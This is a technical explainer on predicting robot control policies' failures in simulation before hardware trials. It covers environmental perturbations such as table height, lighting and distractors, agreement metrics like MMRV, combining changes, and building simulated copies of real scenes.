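# Predictive red teaming of robot control policies: finding failures in simulation before hardware trials

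## What a robot policy is and what has to be predicted

Predictive red teaming means working out where a robot's control program will fail, and how often, before anyone runs the robot there. This program, called a policy, is usually a neural network, and it turns what the robot senses into its next movements. "Red teaming" was originally a military term for having a group play the enemy and look for weaknesses in a plan. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied the term to robot policies in this predictive sense.

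Their robot arm picks objects off a table, guided by one camera overhead and another on its wrist. It learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects in varied places, and it succeeded about 65% of the time under the conditions it had trained for. The success rate fell to about 10% when the team changed the height of the table, but barely changed when a person stood closer to the table than anyone had in the training data.

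A sensible engineer could easily have predicted the opposite. The policy had coped with objects all over the table, so a height change of a few centimetres might seem unlikely to matter, while a person would be a large, unfamiliar addition to the image.

### Why the weak points are hard to guess

The policy learned by imitation. Its training data are recordings that pair what the robot sensed at each moment (the observation, o) with the movement that followed (the action, a). Here a motion-planning program produced the movements, though in many projects a human steers the arm. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

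L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | o)

over all the recorded pairs. Nothing outside the recordings enters that sum. Two networks can reach the same low value and still do quite different things under blue light, because no blue-lit image ever contributed a term. Mistakes also build on one another: each action helps to decide what the robot senses next, so a small error can carry the arm to a position that no demonstration passed through.

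The grasping policy is a diffusion policy, which generates movements roughly the way image generators make pictures. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by a summary of the camera images, the arm's own position and the operator's choice of object. The simpler of the team's two versions produces one second of motion at a time, and the arm carries out the whole second before the network computes the next. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take their instructions in words. *ActionCache* (2026) describes them as a network that handles images and text plus an "action head" that converts the network's internal representation into movements, often by diffusion or a closely related method. The difference matters little for the table-height puzzle, since VLAs also learn their movements from demonstrations.

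A separate experiment offers a likely mechanism. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned the policy π0 to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at that height, but in 0 of 30 at each of two other heights, 72 cm and 90 cm. The team then shifted the arm-position reading that the network received to match the new table height, without changing the network itself, and the policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at both heights.

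The obstacle was the policy's reliance on the arm's height, not the images. In the demonstrations, the arm's height predicted the next movement as well as the image did, and the network had come to depend on it. When the team trained the policy without the arm-position input, it scored 30 out of 30 at 72 cm and 17 out of 30 at 90 cm. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, the score at 90 cm rose to 29.

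The policy of Majumdar and colleagues also takes the arm's position as an input, so the same thing may have happened with their robot. But moving their table also moved the objects relative to the fixed overhead camera, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) study the general problem of shortcuts, which are features irrelevant to the task that happened to correlate with the right action during training. In one test, they fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of task C from viewpoint A and task D from viewpoint B. When asked to do task D from viewpoint A, the policy did task C, because it had linked the movement to the camera angle and ignored the instruction.

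They also derive how strong such a link is when two batches of demonstrations have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. On a scale from 0 (the viewpoint gives no clue to the task) to 1 (the viewpoint settles it), the strength is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints inside each batch. With a single task and a single viewpoint per batch, C is 0 and the link is perfect. Give each batch two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, and C becomes 4 and the link falls to one half.

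Looking for links of this kind in a policy's training data can reveal only some of its weak points. When two cues agree throughout the data, it is impossible to tell from the data which one the network will use. The demonstrations for the grasping policy had fixed lighting and a fixed pink table covering, so anyone could have listed coloured light and new backdrops as missing. But they could not have told from that list how much each change would lower the success rate. Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies with different architectures on the same demonstrations. Both succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions, but one was more vulnerable than the other to blue light and to the change of table height.

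Policies from different laboratories differ even more. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change in simulation. Two of them, π0 and UniVLA, scored almost the same on the unchanged tasks (94.2% and 95.2%), and those scores gave no sign of how differently the changes would affect them. When the arm started in a different position, π0 dropped to 6.6% and UniVLA to 50.3%. When the camera images were noisy, the order reversed, and π0 scored 79.4% to UniVLA's 25.3%.

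Some distractors (objects or people in view that have no part in the task) do far more harm than the person at the table did. In the real-robot tests in *Ego Guidance* (2026), distractors hurt π0.5, a later relative of π0, more than the two other visual changes tested, cutting its average success over two tasks from 90% to 35%. These distractors were lookalikes, such as a carrot beside the cucumber that the robot had to move. The figures are rough because each task had only ten trials per condition, and on one task a checkered tablecloth did slightly more harm than the lookalikes. Still, the result is nearly the opposite of the opening case, so "robust to distractors" is too coarse a description of any policy.

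### The formal problem

Majumdar and colleagues state the problem in terms of scenarios. A scenario, ξ, is everything that defines one attempt at a task: the task, the objects, the lighting, the backdrop and the starting state. Formally, it is a partially observable Markov decision process (the standard mathematical model of an agent acting on incomplete information) together with an initial state. The nominal distribution, D_nom, describes how scenarios vary in the conditions the policy is meant for. For instance, objects and their positions change from one attempt to the next, while the lighting stays much the same.

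For an environmental factor f, such as the height of the table, D_f is the distribution of scenarios in which that factor has changed relative to D_nom. A policy π has expected reward R_nom under D_nom and R_f under D_f, both between 0 and 1. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected reward is the probability of success. In the opening case, R_nom is then about 0.65, and R_f is about 0.10 for the table height and close to 0.65 for the person.

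The red team receives the policy, a set of observations from nominal scenarios (some of them held back from training) and the value of R_nom. It may run the policy on any image it likes and may also inspect the network's internal values. It gets no hardware trials from D_f. With that it has two goals:

1. Rank the factors by how much each one lowers performance.
2. Predict the actual value of R_f for every factor.

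Ranking conditions is easier than predicting success rates, and it is enough for some purposes. A team with time to record new demonstrations in three conditions needs to know which three are worst, but not whether the success rate in the worst one is 10% or 20%. A warehouse operator deciding whether to use the robot under the warehouse's own lighting needs the success rate itself. Majumdar and colleagues mention a third use, choosing between policies, which can require either. Ranking the conditions separately for each policy does not show which policy does better in a given room.

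R_f is an average, so it can hide large differences within a factor. A policy with an R_f of 0.60 may fail four attempts in ten with every kind of object, or it may pick up every soft toy and drop nearly every can. If the difference matters, the red team has to define narrower factors, and the formulation sets no limit on how narrow they can be.

A further complication is that D_f describes the room, while the policy receives only sensor readings of it. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the light in a room to about one eleventh and ran four policies on a low-cost arm. The camera images came out barely darker, so a prediction based on images darkened to match the room would have used inputs that this robot never received.

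### How it differs from neighbouring problems

Red teams for language models look for prompts that draw out biased, harmful or otherwise unwanted text. They can confirm a failure within moments by trying the prompt on the model itself. Predictive red teaming forecasts a robot policy's failures without trying the conditions on the robot, so the red team has to consider its own errors as well as the policy's. The conditions also differ in kind, since they can be ordinary changes, such as a blue lamp, that nobody designed to deceive the robot. Some work on robots is closer to language-model red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues cite one project that searches for instructions a robot policy handles badly, and another that uses prompts to get robots driven by language models to break their safety rules.

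Runtime failure detection is closer to predictive red teaming, and the two share some tools. A runtime monitor reads the robot's sensors while it works and raises an alarm, stops the arm or calls for help when something looks wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and discusses such monitors alongside methods that evaluate a whole policy from generated attempts. A monitor judges the attempt in progress, whereas predictive red teaming estimates how the policy will perform across all attempts in a condition the robot has not yet met, early enough to change the training data or the choice of site. Even an excellent monitor may not help with those decisions, because the robot has to be in the bad condition before the monitor can detect a problem.

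Off-policy evaluation, a third related problem from reinforcement learning, uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would do. Predictive red teaming keeps the same policy but changes its surroundings.

So where can the forecast come from, without the robot? The research so far offers three ways.

- A physics simulator computes motion and contact from explicit equations and renders what the cameras would see, and the policy then acts in that artificial scene.
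- Image editing changes real camera images from normal attempts (adding a person, say, or turning the light blue), and a detector estimates from the policy's internal response how often it would fail.
- A world model, usually a video generator trained on robot data, produces the images that would follow from the policy's actions, so that the policy acts inside generated video.

### How to tell whether a prediction was right

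To check any of these methods, a team has to measure success on the real robot in some of the conditions and compare the results with the predictions. Four measures of agreement recur in the literature. In their definitions, R_i is the real success rate in condition i, P_i is the predicted rate, and n is the number of conditions.

**Mean absolute error** is the average gap between the two, (1/n) Σ |P_i − R_i|. Zero is perfect.

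**Spearman's rank correlation** compares only the predicted and real orderings of the conditions. If there are n conditions with no ties, and d_i is the difference between condition i's real and predicted ranks, then ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)). It ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order).

**Pearson's correlation** measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one plots predicted against real success. With P̄ and R̄ for the two averages,

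r = Σ (P_i − P̄)(R_i − R̄) / √( Σ (P_i − P̄)² · Σ (R_i − R̄)² )

and it too runs from −1 to 1.

**Mean maximum rank violation**, or MMRV, comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who wanted a ranking measure that takes account of how much a mistake matters. For each pair of conditions, the violation is zero if the prediction has them in the right order, and otherwise equals the real gap between them:

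violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if (P_i < P_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j), and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

This metric averages each condition's worst misordering. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Li and colleagues defined it for comparing policies, but it works the same way for conditions.

In an invented example with four conditions, the real success rates are 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, and a method predicts 0.55, 0.57, 0.30 and 0.20. The gaps are 0.10, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.10, so the mean absolute error is 0.083. The method swaps the order of the first two conditions and ranks the others correctly, so Σ d_i² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Pearson's r is 0.95. The real success rates of the swapped pair differ by 0.05, so those two conditions have rank violations of 0.05 each and the other two have none. MMRV is the average of these four values, 0.025.

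The table sets this prediction (A) beside three others for the same four conditions.

| Prediction | Predicted success | Mean absolute error | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.57, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| B: two worst conditions swapped | 0.60, 0.55, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| C: half the real value | 0.325, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.219 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
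| D: same guess everywhere | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.188 | undefined | undefined | 0.213 |

A and B have the same Spearman correlation because each swaps one pair of neighbours. But A swaps the conditions at 65% and 60%, a difference that a handful of hardware trials could easily produce by chance, while B swaps those at 40% and 10%, which would lead a team to collect data in the wrong condition. MMRV is six times higher for B. Li and colleagues criticised ordinary rank correlation for ignoring the size of such gaps. They criticised Pearson's r because tiny differences can change it widely when all the real values lie close together.

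Prediction C is the one to remember. It has the order exactly right, and three of the four measures call it perfect. Yet someone who needs at least 50% success would reject every condition on the strength of it, including the two where the robot manages 60% and 65%. Its mean absolute error is even larger than that of D, which contains no information about the conditions at all. (D is also a reminder that an average error of 0.19 may be nothing to boast of. It depends on how far apart the real success rates are.)

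Real methods can produce predictions similar to C. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used generated video to predict how four kinds of change would affect one policy. The MMRV was 0.06 and Pearson's r was 0.86, but the predicted success rates were too low. Li and colleagues say they aim to predict relative performance, not to reproduce the real results exactly. That is a reasonable aim for comparing policies, but it leaves the second of the two goals unmet.

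Even good predictors with similar correlations can differ in how close their predicted scores are to the actual ones. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares learned models on a block-pushing task, using a simulator in place of the real robot. Two of the models had almost the same correlation with the simulator's scores (0.926 and 0.928), but the first had about twice the average error of the second (0.0203 and 0.0100).

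The direction of the errors also matters, so *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on surgical robots, also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of P_i − R_i with the signs kept. For prediction C it is −0.219, and the method is too pessimistic in every condition, so a simple correction might repair it. For prediction A it is only −0.033, because three underestimates partly cancel an overestimate in the fourth condition, where A predicted two successes in ten and the robot achieved one. For safety, this is the worst condition to overestimate, because the robot usually fails in it.

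Four conditions are too few for a rank correlation to mean much. Swapping two adjacent conditions in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.2 when there are four conditions, but by less than 0.01 when there are twelve. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods to compare on each task, so it pools sixteen pairs of method and task before computing its correlations.

Finally, a correlation between simulated and real results applies only to what was compared. Many published correlations are calculated across policies. They show that a simulator can distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but not that it can distinguish a harmful backdrop from a harmless one for a single policy. A correlation also applies only to the outcome measured. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real rates of task success, but 0.09 for rates of safety violations on the same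 robot and in the same scenes.

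## Choosing which lighting, backdrops, distractors and other changes to test

Every prediction method needs a list of conditions, and the best place to start that list is the site where the robot will work. Suppose a team wants to move a robot arm that follows verbal instructions from its laboratory to a packing station. Someone spends a day at the station and notes how it differs from the training data. Low sun comes through a window in the afternoon. The bench is bare steel and stands 5 cm higher than the laboratory table. A scanner and a tape dispenser lie near the boxes, people reach across, and some of the tins are heavier. The staff say "grab the soup" where the demonstrations say "pick up the can". The team treats each difference as an environmental factor and uses the recorded extremes as the ends of its range.

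Testers who list changes by looking around will favour those that are easy to see. A taxonomy helps them find what they missed.

### Sorting the changes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, by how they affect the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if it alters the camera images at the start of an attempt, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if the robot must move differently to succeed. A change can be more than one of these, so there are seven possible categories. Within these, the paper lists 22 finer "axes". The table applies the three tests to the kinds of change that matter most here.

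| Change | Alters the first images | Alters the instruction | Alters the movement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | yes | no | no |
| Backdrop, colour of the work surface | yes | no | no |
| Distractor out of the arm's way | yes | no | no |
| Camera pose | yes | no | no |
| Clutter in the arm's way | yes | no | yes |
| Object position, table height | yes | no | yes |
| New object to pick up | yes | yes | yes |
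| Same request in other words | no | yes | no |
| Request for another object already in view | no | yes | yes |
| Mass or friction of an object | no | no | yes |

Distractors take up two rows because they can cause failures in different ways. An object may resemble the target, hide it from a camera, or stand in the arm's path. Fei and colleagues illustrate failures such as a policy mistaking a nearby object for the target plate and an arm hitting a distractor because it did not turn to avoid it. A distractor's size alone is a poor guide to how much it will hurt performance. In the Veo study, soft toys of 3–4 inches and of 10–12 inches both hurt performance less than an unfamiliar object to pick up did, but a carrot beside a cucumber hurt it a great deal in the tests described earlier. The team at the packing station should therefore also vary how much a distractor looks like the target, how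 close it is to the target, and whether it blocks a camera's view.

Clutter can also cause problems that a success rate doesn't measure. *RoboPRO* (2026) counts collisions as well as successes in crowded simulated scenes. On tasks with a single skill, π0.5 hit something in 19% of attempts, and nearly half of the attempts with a collision still ended in success. On tasks that chained two to four skills, the collision rate was 32%. NVIDIA describes a similar case from its RoboLab benchmark, where a robot told to put plastic bottles in a bin also put in an orange and still met the formal goal.

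The result of a camera test can depend on which camera is changed. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame but left the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. A test that moves only the fixed camera therefore leaves such a policy with an undisturbed view from the wrist. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) removes the wrist image from its tests for this reason. That makes sense for isolating the effect of one camera, but tests used to forecast performance at a particular site should include the camera changes likely to occur there. For example, someone might knock the tripod and move only the fixed camera, but afternoon sun would affect both cameras.

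Tests of instruction wording need more than paraphrases. Rewording the instruction reduced success fairly little in Fei and colleagues' tests, but they found that this was partly because some policies ignored the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open VLA OpenVLA, did almost as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was left blank. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has four wording conditions that would expose policies that ignore the instruction: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random words, and no instruction.

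Some changes are not visible on camera before the robot acts. A heavy tin looks the same as a light one until the gripper starts to lift it. Gao and colleagues include an object's mass, friction and fragility in this category, along with the friction and temperature of the surroundings. An edited photograph of the starting scene cannot represent any of these, but a physics simulator can vary mass and friction directly. Faults in the robot may also be invisible in advance. One test in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a suite about hardware set-up, rotates every movement command by 2 to 25 degrees, as a miscalibrated camera-to-arm alignment would.

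### How far to move each factor

A failed test shows little about a policy if no policy could have passed. Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) therefore set some ranges separately for each task in *THE COLOSSEUM*, an early suite of simulated tests. They let the object shrink or grow by 25% in a basketball task but by only 5% in a hockey task, and made sure that the scripted controller that produced the demonstrations still worked. *LIBERO-RIG* is more thorough. In each of its conditions, either a controller that knew the exact fault or at least one of the tested policies had completed the task, and camera changes are also checked to make sure the goal stays in view.

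Without a check that each task is still possible, the worst scores are hard to interpret. *LIBERO-Plus* sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level contains the tasks that all four reference policies failed. Some of these tasks may be impossible.

Even a feasible change can make the task itself harder. When Pumacay and colleagues applied all their changes at once, the success rate of a policy called PerAct fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. After they trained it on demonstrations that included all the changes, it reached 27.5%. Unfamiliarity therefore explained most of the original loss, but about 7 points remained after the policy had seen such scenes.

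*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) sets a stricter rule that a change must not alter the goal, the success criteria or the required movements. This helps to isolate perception faults, but it would exclude the higher bench at the packing station, which the robot will certainly encounter. The looser rule is better for a deployment forecast because it allows any change under which a capable policy could still do the task, even if it had to move differently.

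Different kinds of change also lack a common scale, so a tester can't say how many degrees of camera rotation equal a given amount of blue light. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) uses predefined physical ranges for camera, lighting and sensor changes, and bases disturbances to the arm's movement on measurements of how far the arm strays from its commands. Setting the scales is easier for a team with a particular site in mind, because it can measure the site.

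Whether a factor seems to matter can depend on the range tested. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Liao, Cui and colleagues ran 2,331 hardware trials with versions of π0 fine-tuned for three tasks, varying the object's position, the camera viewpoint and the table height. Table height mattered least, but the demonstrations included tables at 1 and 3 inches above a reference level, and the new height was halfway between, at 2 inches. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, π0 was trained at one table height and failed every time the table was moved by 8 or 10 cm. Any claim about π0's sensitivity to table height therefore needs to specify the training heights and the size of the move.

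Two off-nominal settings per factor are a sensible minimum, one that occurs at the site on an ordinary day and one at the extreme. With only one, a team cannot tell whether the policy's performance declines gradually or collapses suddenly.

### What the test suites have found

*THE COLOSSEUM* covers 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors, including colour, texture, size, lighting, distractors, camera pose, mass and friction. Pumacay and colleagues trained four policies on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, added a fifth system that needed no training, and ran 25 attempts per task in each condition. A single change typically cut the success rate by 30–50% relative to the unperturbed rate, and all changes together cut it by at least 75%. Distractors and changes to the target object's colour and the lighting reduced success the most overall. Changing the camera pose badly affected the two policies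 that worked from flat images, but hardly affected the two that first rebuilt the scene in three dimensions. Only the three-dimensional policies gave usable results on mass and friction, because the others could not do the relevant tasks even without changes.

The team also checked the simulated results against a real arm. They printed copies of the objects for four tasks, trained one PerAct policy on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, and ran each for three sets of ten attempts per condition. Agreement between the simulated and real results, measured by R² (for a straight-line fit, the square of Pearson's correlation), averaged 0.614. It was 0.74 to 0.94 for seven factors, including distractors, light colour and table colour, but only 0.46 to 0.52 for object colour, table texture and camera pose.

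A high R² for a factor does not establish that the simulation ranks the factors correctly. The points behind each R² were results on different tasks, so a high value may mean only that tasks which are hard in simulation are also hard in reality. The simulated and real policies were also separately trained networks, so the experiment did not test whether simulation can predict a given policy's failures. Each factor had only two variants on the real robot. Some large effects did carry over from simulation. Changing the object's colour cut real success by 82.6%, while changing its size did no harm.

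*LIBERO-Plus* studied the same question for VLAs. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, across seven factors. The table shows how much each factor reduced success, calculated from their results for ten policies.

| Factor | Average loss (percentage points) | Smallest to largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pose of the fixed camera | 62 | 19 to 91 |
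| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The last column shows why the averages are unreliable on their own. Lighting changes lowered one policy's success rate by 6 points and another's by 72. Fei and colleagues attribute much of this spread to the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less with the light. "Object layout" also combines two factors. For five of the policies, adding objects made only a marginal difference, but moving the target object lowered success sharply.

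(The published benchmark is harder than the set behind this table. Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or nearly all of their baseline policies solved, which left 10,030. A low score on it partly reflects that selection.)

Work from 2026 suggests that newer VLAs handle changes in appearance better than older ones, but not changes in viewpoint. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports *LIBERO-Plus* results for a policy called w²VLA. Changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered its score by less than 2 points. New object layouts lowered it by 21.3 points, and new camera poses lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) notes that VLATest, a separate suite, also shows large drops in performance when the camera moves.

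The results on hardware are mostly similar. Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs on four base tasks and 55 variations of them, with five trials per condition, for a total of 885. Purely visual changes generally did less harm than changes that required new movements, though viewpoint was again an exception. Liao and colleagues found that object position mattered most and camera viewpoint slightly less.

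So the suites agree fairly well on camera pose for policies that work from flat images. They disagree about light and colour, which were among the worst factors in *THE COLOSSEUM* and among the mildest for w²VLA. The results differ partly because the policies that Pumacay and colleagues trained had seen far less varied data than a modern VLA, and the design of two of them largely avoided the camera problem. The test ranges also differ. *THE COLOSSEUM* turned its cameras by at most 0.05 in each angle, about 3 degrees if the unit is radians. *LIBERO-Plus* swung its camera around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees and moved it up to twice as far away. Few tripods would shift that much unnoticed, and if the camera at the packing station is bolted to the bench, a turn of two or three degrees is a more useful test than one of 50.

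Training can also change which factors matter most. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 attempts with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, distractors, instruction wording and noise. Success under new camera poses rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success under new starting poses of the arm, which they did not vary in training, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Published rankings can therefore suggest which changes to test, but their order of importance has to be measured on the policy being tested.

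Tests from one category also can't replace tests from another. Gao and colleagues examined whether VLAs that did comparatively well on one axis also did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between two visual axes, but 0.02 between axes from different categories. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of models, but they are a reason to test at least one factor from each category.

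### Single changes and combinations

Several conditions will change at once at the packing station. For example, low sun may arrive while somebody is leaning across the bench. The number of combinations grows very fast as factors are added. Twelve factors with two off-nominal settings each give 24 single changes and 264 double changes (66 pairs of factors, with four ways to set each pair). If every factor can take any of its three settings, including the nominal one, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. A hardware trial took Liao and colleagues about a minute, including resetting the scene, so running each combination once would take about a year of continuous work.

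Could a team test the single changes and calculate the rest? With R_i and R_j for the success rates under two single changes, and R_nom for the nominal rate, there are two simple guesses at the rate under both:

losses add: R_i + R_j − R_nom

failures are independent: R_i × R_j / R_nom

If the nominal success rate is 0.9 and each change alone lowers it to 0.6, the first formula gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.4. The second result is never lower than the first, because independent changes sometimes spoil the same attempt and the first formula counts that failure twice.

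Suppose blue light alone makes the policy fail in 20 of 100 starting arrangements, and a new backdrop alone also makes it fail in 20. If the same 20 arrangements fail in both cases, success with both changes is 80%. If they are different arrangements, it is 60%. Success can fall below 60% only if some arrangements fail under the combination although the policy handled each change alone. Such a result is worrying because testing one factor at a time could not have revealed those failures.

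Fei and colleagues ran the relevant experiment in simulation, testing OpenVLA-OFT under six single changes and all 15 pairs, with 2,000 attempts each. Every pair came out below the independence figure, and for 12 of the 15 the deviation was statistically significant at the 5% level. Fewer pairs did worse than the sum of their losses. Taking the policy's usual 97.1% as the nominal rate, seven pairs did, and five of those missed by less than 4 points, which may be little more than sampling error. The clear cases both involve the background:

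- A new background with a new camera pose gave 37.7%, where adding the losses predicts 46.0%.
- A new background with image noise gave 51.1%, where adding the losses predicts 60.2%.

Both would remain below the sum even if the nominal rate were 100%. Severe changes showed the opposite pattern. Adding the losses from a new camera pose and a new starting pose predicts a rate just below zero, but the actual rate was 19%.

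*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports much larger drops from combining changes. Cosmos Policy succeeded in at least 81.7% of attempts under each of four single changes, but in only 11.7% to 12.9% when those changes were combined in two pairs and one triple. The paper notes that a combination doing worse than the worst of its changes alone does not by itself prove an interaction, since separate failures can accumulate. But adding the separate losses would predict at least 65% success for any of these combinations, so the drops are much too large for that explanation.

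In hardware tests, however, Liao and colleagues found that changing the camera viewpoint and table height together lowered performance by roughly the sum of the drops from each change alone. But their new table height lay between two heights in the training data, and their new camera position lay between two trained positions. They also gave failed attempts partial credit for getting closer to the object. Adding the separate drops may be a fair approximation for modest changes like these, but it is not safe as a general rule, and the exceptions are the cases a red team most needs to find.

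The first pairs of changes to test should come from the site, since some changes occur together there. At the packing station, low sun comes with hard shadows on bare steel, and the busy hour brings both clutter and people's arms. Pumacay and colleagues matched some of their combinations to three real scenes, a workbench, a dining table and a study table, instead of mixing factors at random.

The next pairs to test are those in which one change removes what the policy relies on to handle the other. For example, if a policy tolerates poor lighting because of its wrist camera, the test to add is poor lighting with an object blocking that camera.

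Changes that the policy tolerates individually deserve more combination tests than changes that make it fail on their own. If a new camera pose alone brings success down to 10%, a second change can't lower it much further, and the team already knows that it must fix the camera or collect more data. If the policy tolerates six of the twelve factors individually at their extreme settings, those six form only 15 pairs to test. If the shortened list is still too long, an automated search can use the results so far to pick the next combination.

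When testing combinations, it is better to change two factors at a time than to pack many pairs into each run, as software testers often do. A standard software-testing design covers every pair of settings for twelve three-level factors in 27 runs, but each run would have eight factors off-nominal on average. Judging by the all-changes result in *THE COLOSSEUM*, the policy would fail most of these runs, and nobody could tell which pair caused the failure. It is also better to use the same starting arrangements for each change alone and for the pair. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* pairs its trials in this way, and the matched outcomes identify the arrangements that fail only under the combination.

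## Predicting failure in a physics simulator built from the real scene

The team can try out its list of conditions for the packing station on a copy of the station in a physics simulator. The copy has to resemble the real station, because scores in a generic simulated kitchen may not predict how well policies work on the robot. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several VLAs for the LIBERO benchmark. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, but on a real arm the same policies ranged from weak to strong.

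### Building the copy

A simulator needs each object's solid shape to compute contact and its surface appearance to draw what the cameras would see. Jain and colleagues get both from video. Someone films the scene slowly for two to five minutes, with a printed calibration board in view to set the scale. Software calculates where the camera was in each frame, then fits a Gaussian splat to the frames.

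A Gaussian splat stores a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, an orientation, a size, a colour and an opacity, and the renderer draws a view by projecting the blobs onto the image and blending them. To fit the blobs, the software draws the scene from each position the camera occupied, compares the drawing Î_k with the photograph I_k, and adjusts the blobs to reduce

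Σ_k ‖Î_k − I_k‖²

along with two extra terms that keep the blobs lying flat along surfaces. The finished splat can be drawn from new viewpoints and looks close to a photograph. Jain and colleagues also extract a solid mesh from it. The mesh handles collisions and the blobs supply the images.

The robot is scanned separately. Each blob on the arm belongs to one rigid segment, and when that segment rotates by R and shifts by t, a blob at p moves to Rp + t. A generative model builds a three-dimensional shape of each object from a few photographs and fills in the sides that the photographs don't show.

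An older and simpler method is photographic background overlay, which Li and colleagues used in SIMPLER, their 2024 suite of simulated tests. They took one frame of real video, erased the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool, and pasted simulated ones on top:

I = M ⊙ I_sim + (1 − M) ⊙ I_real

Here M is 1 at every pixel that belongs to the simulated robot or objects and 0 elsewhere. The backdrop is a real photograph, so it looks right. But it is flat, so the simulated objects cast no proper shadows on it and the camera can't move, which rules out a wrist camera.

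The simulated cameras then have to match the real ones. Li and colleagues adjusted theirs until the edges of the table and the gripper lined up with a real frame. The policies tested in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, were highly sensitive to any displacement of the wrist camera, so misplacing that camera in simulation could produce failures that the real robot would never have.

The arm must also respond to commands as the real one does. A policy usually sends target positions, and how the arm gets there depends on its stiffness p and damping d, which act like a spring and a brake on each joint. Li and colleagues tuned both by replaying recorded commands in simulation, with no policy involved, and comparing the gripper's path with the recorded one. They minimised

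L(p, d) = (1/T) Σ_t ( ‖x_t − x′_t‖ + φ_t )

where x_t and x′_t are the real and simulated gripper positions at step t, and φ_t is half the angle between the two orientations. Before tuning, the replayed commands missed a drink can that the real robot had picked up. After tuning, the simulated robot picked it up too. The tuning also improved the forecasts. With an average path error of 0.131, the simulator ranked six policies on this task with an MMRV of 0.031. Two poorer settings, with errors of 0.267 and 0.432, gave 0.070 and 0.100. Jain and colleagues found policies that command joint positions easier to simulate than those that command joint velocities, because velocity errors accumulate.

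The next step is to write a detailed rule for success that a program can check. In *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), placing one object next to another succeeds only if the two outlines end up within 2 inches of each other and stay there for five seconds, with the robot no longer touching the object it moved. The attempt fails if any other object moves by more than an inch, a condition that would have caught the orange in the bottle bin. Jain and colleagues instead award partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting, so their average score is not a probability of success.

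Then the policy runs in closed loop. The simulator renders the camera images, the policy computes its next movements from them, the simulator moves the arm and objects, and the cycle repeats until the attempt succeeds or runs out of time. The team should start with nominal conditions, since it already has the real nominal success rate for comparison. A large difference points to a fault in the simulated copy, and testing blue light is of little use until the team finds that fault.

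The team then changes one factor at a time and keeps the starting arrangements the same. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) does this by giving each scene five replacement backgrounds and leaving the objects in front untouched. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work with a system that builds the scene from one video and then generates variants with different objects, new layouts or added distractors. They use the variants mainly to train policies, but a red team could use them as test conditions.

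### What SIMPLER tested

SIMPLER (2024) tests policies that are now old, but it directly compares how sensitive they are to scene changes in simulation and in the real world.

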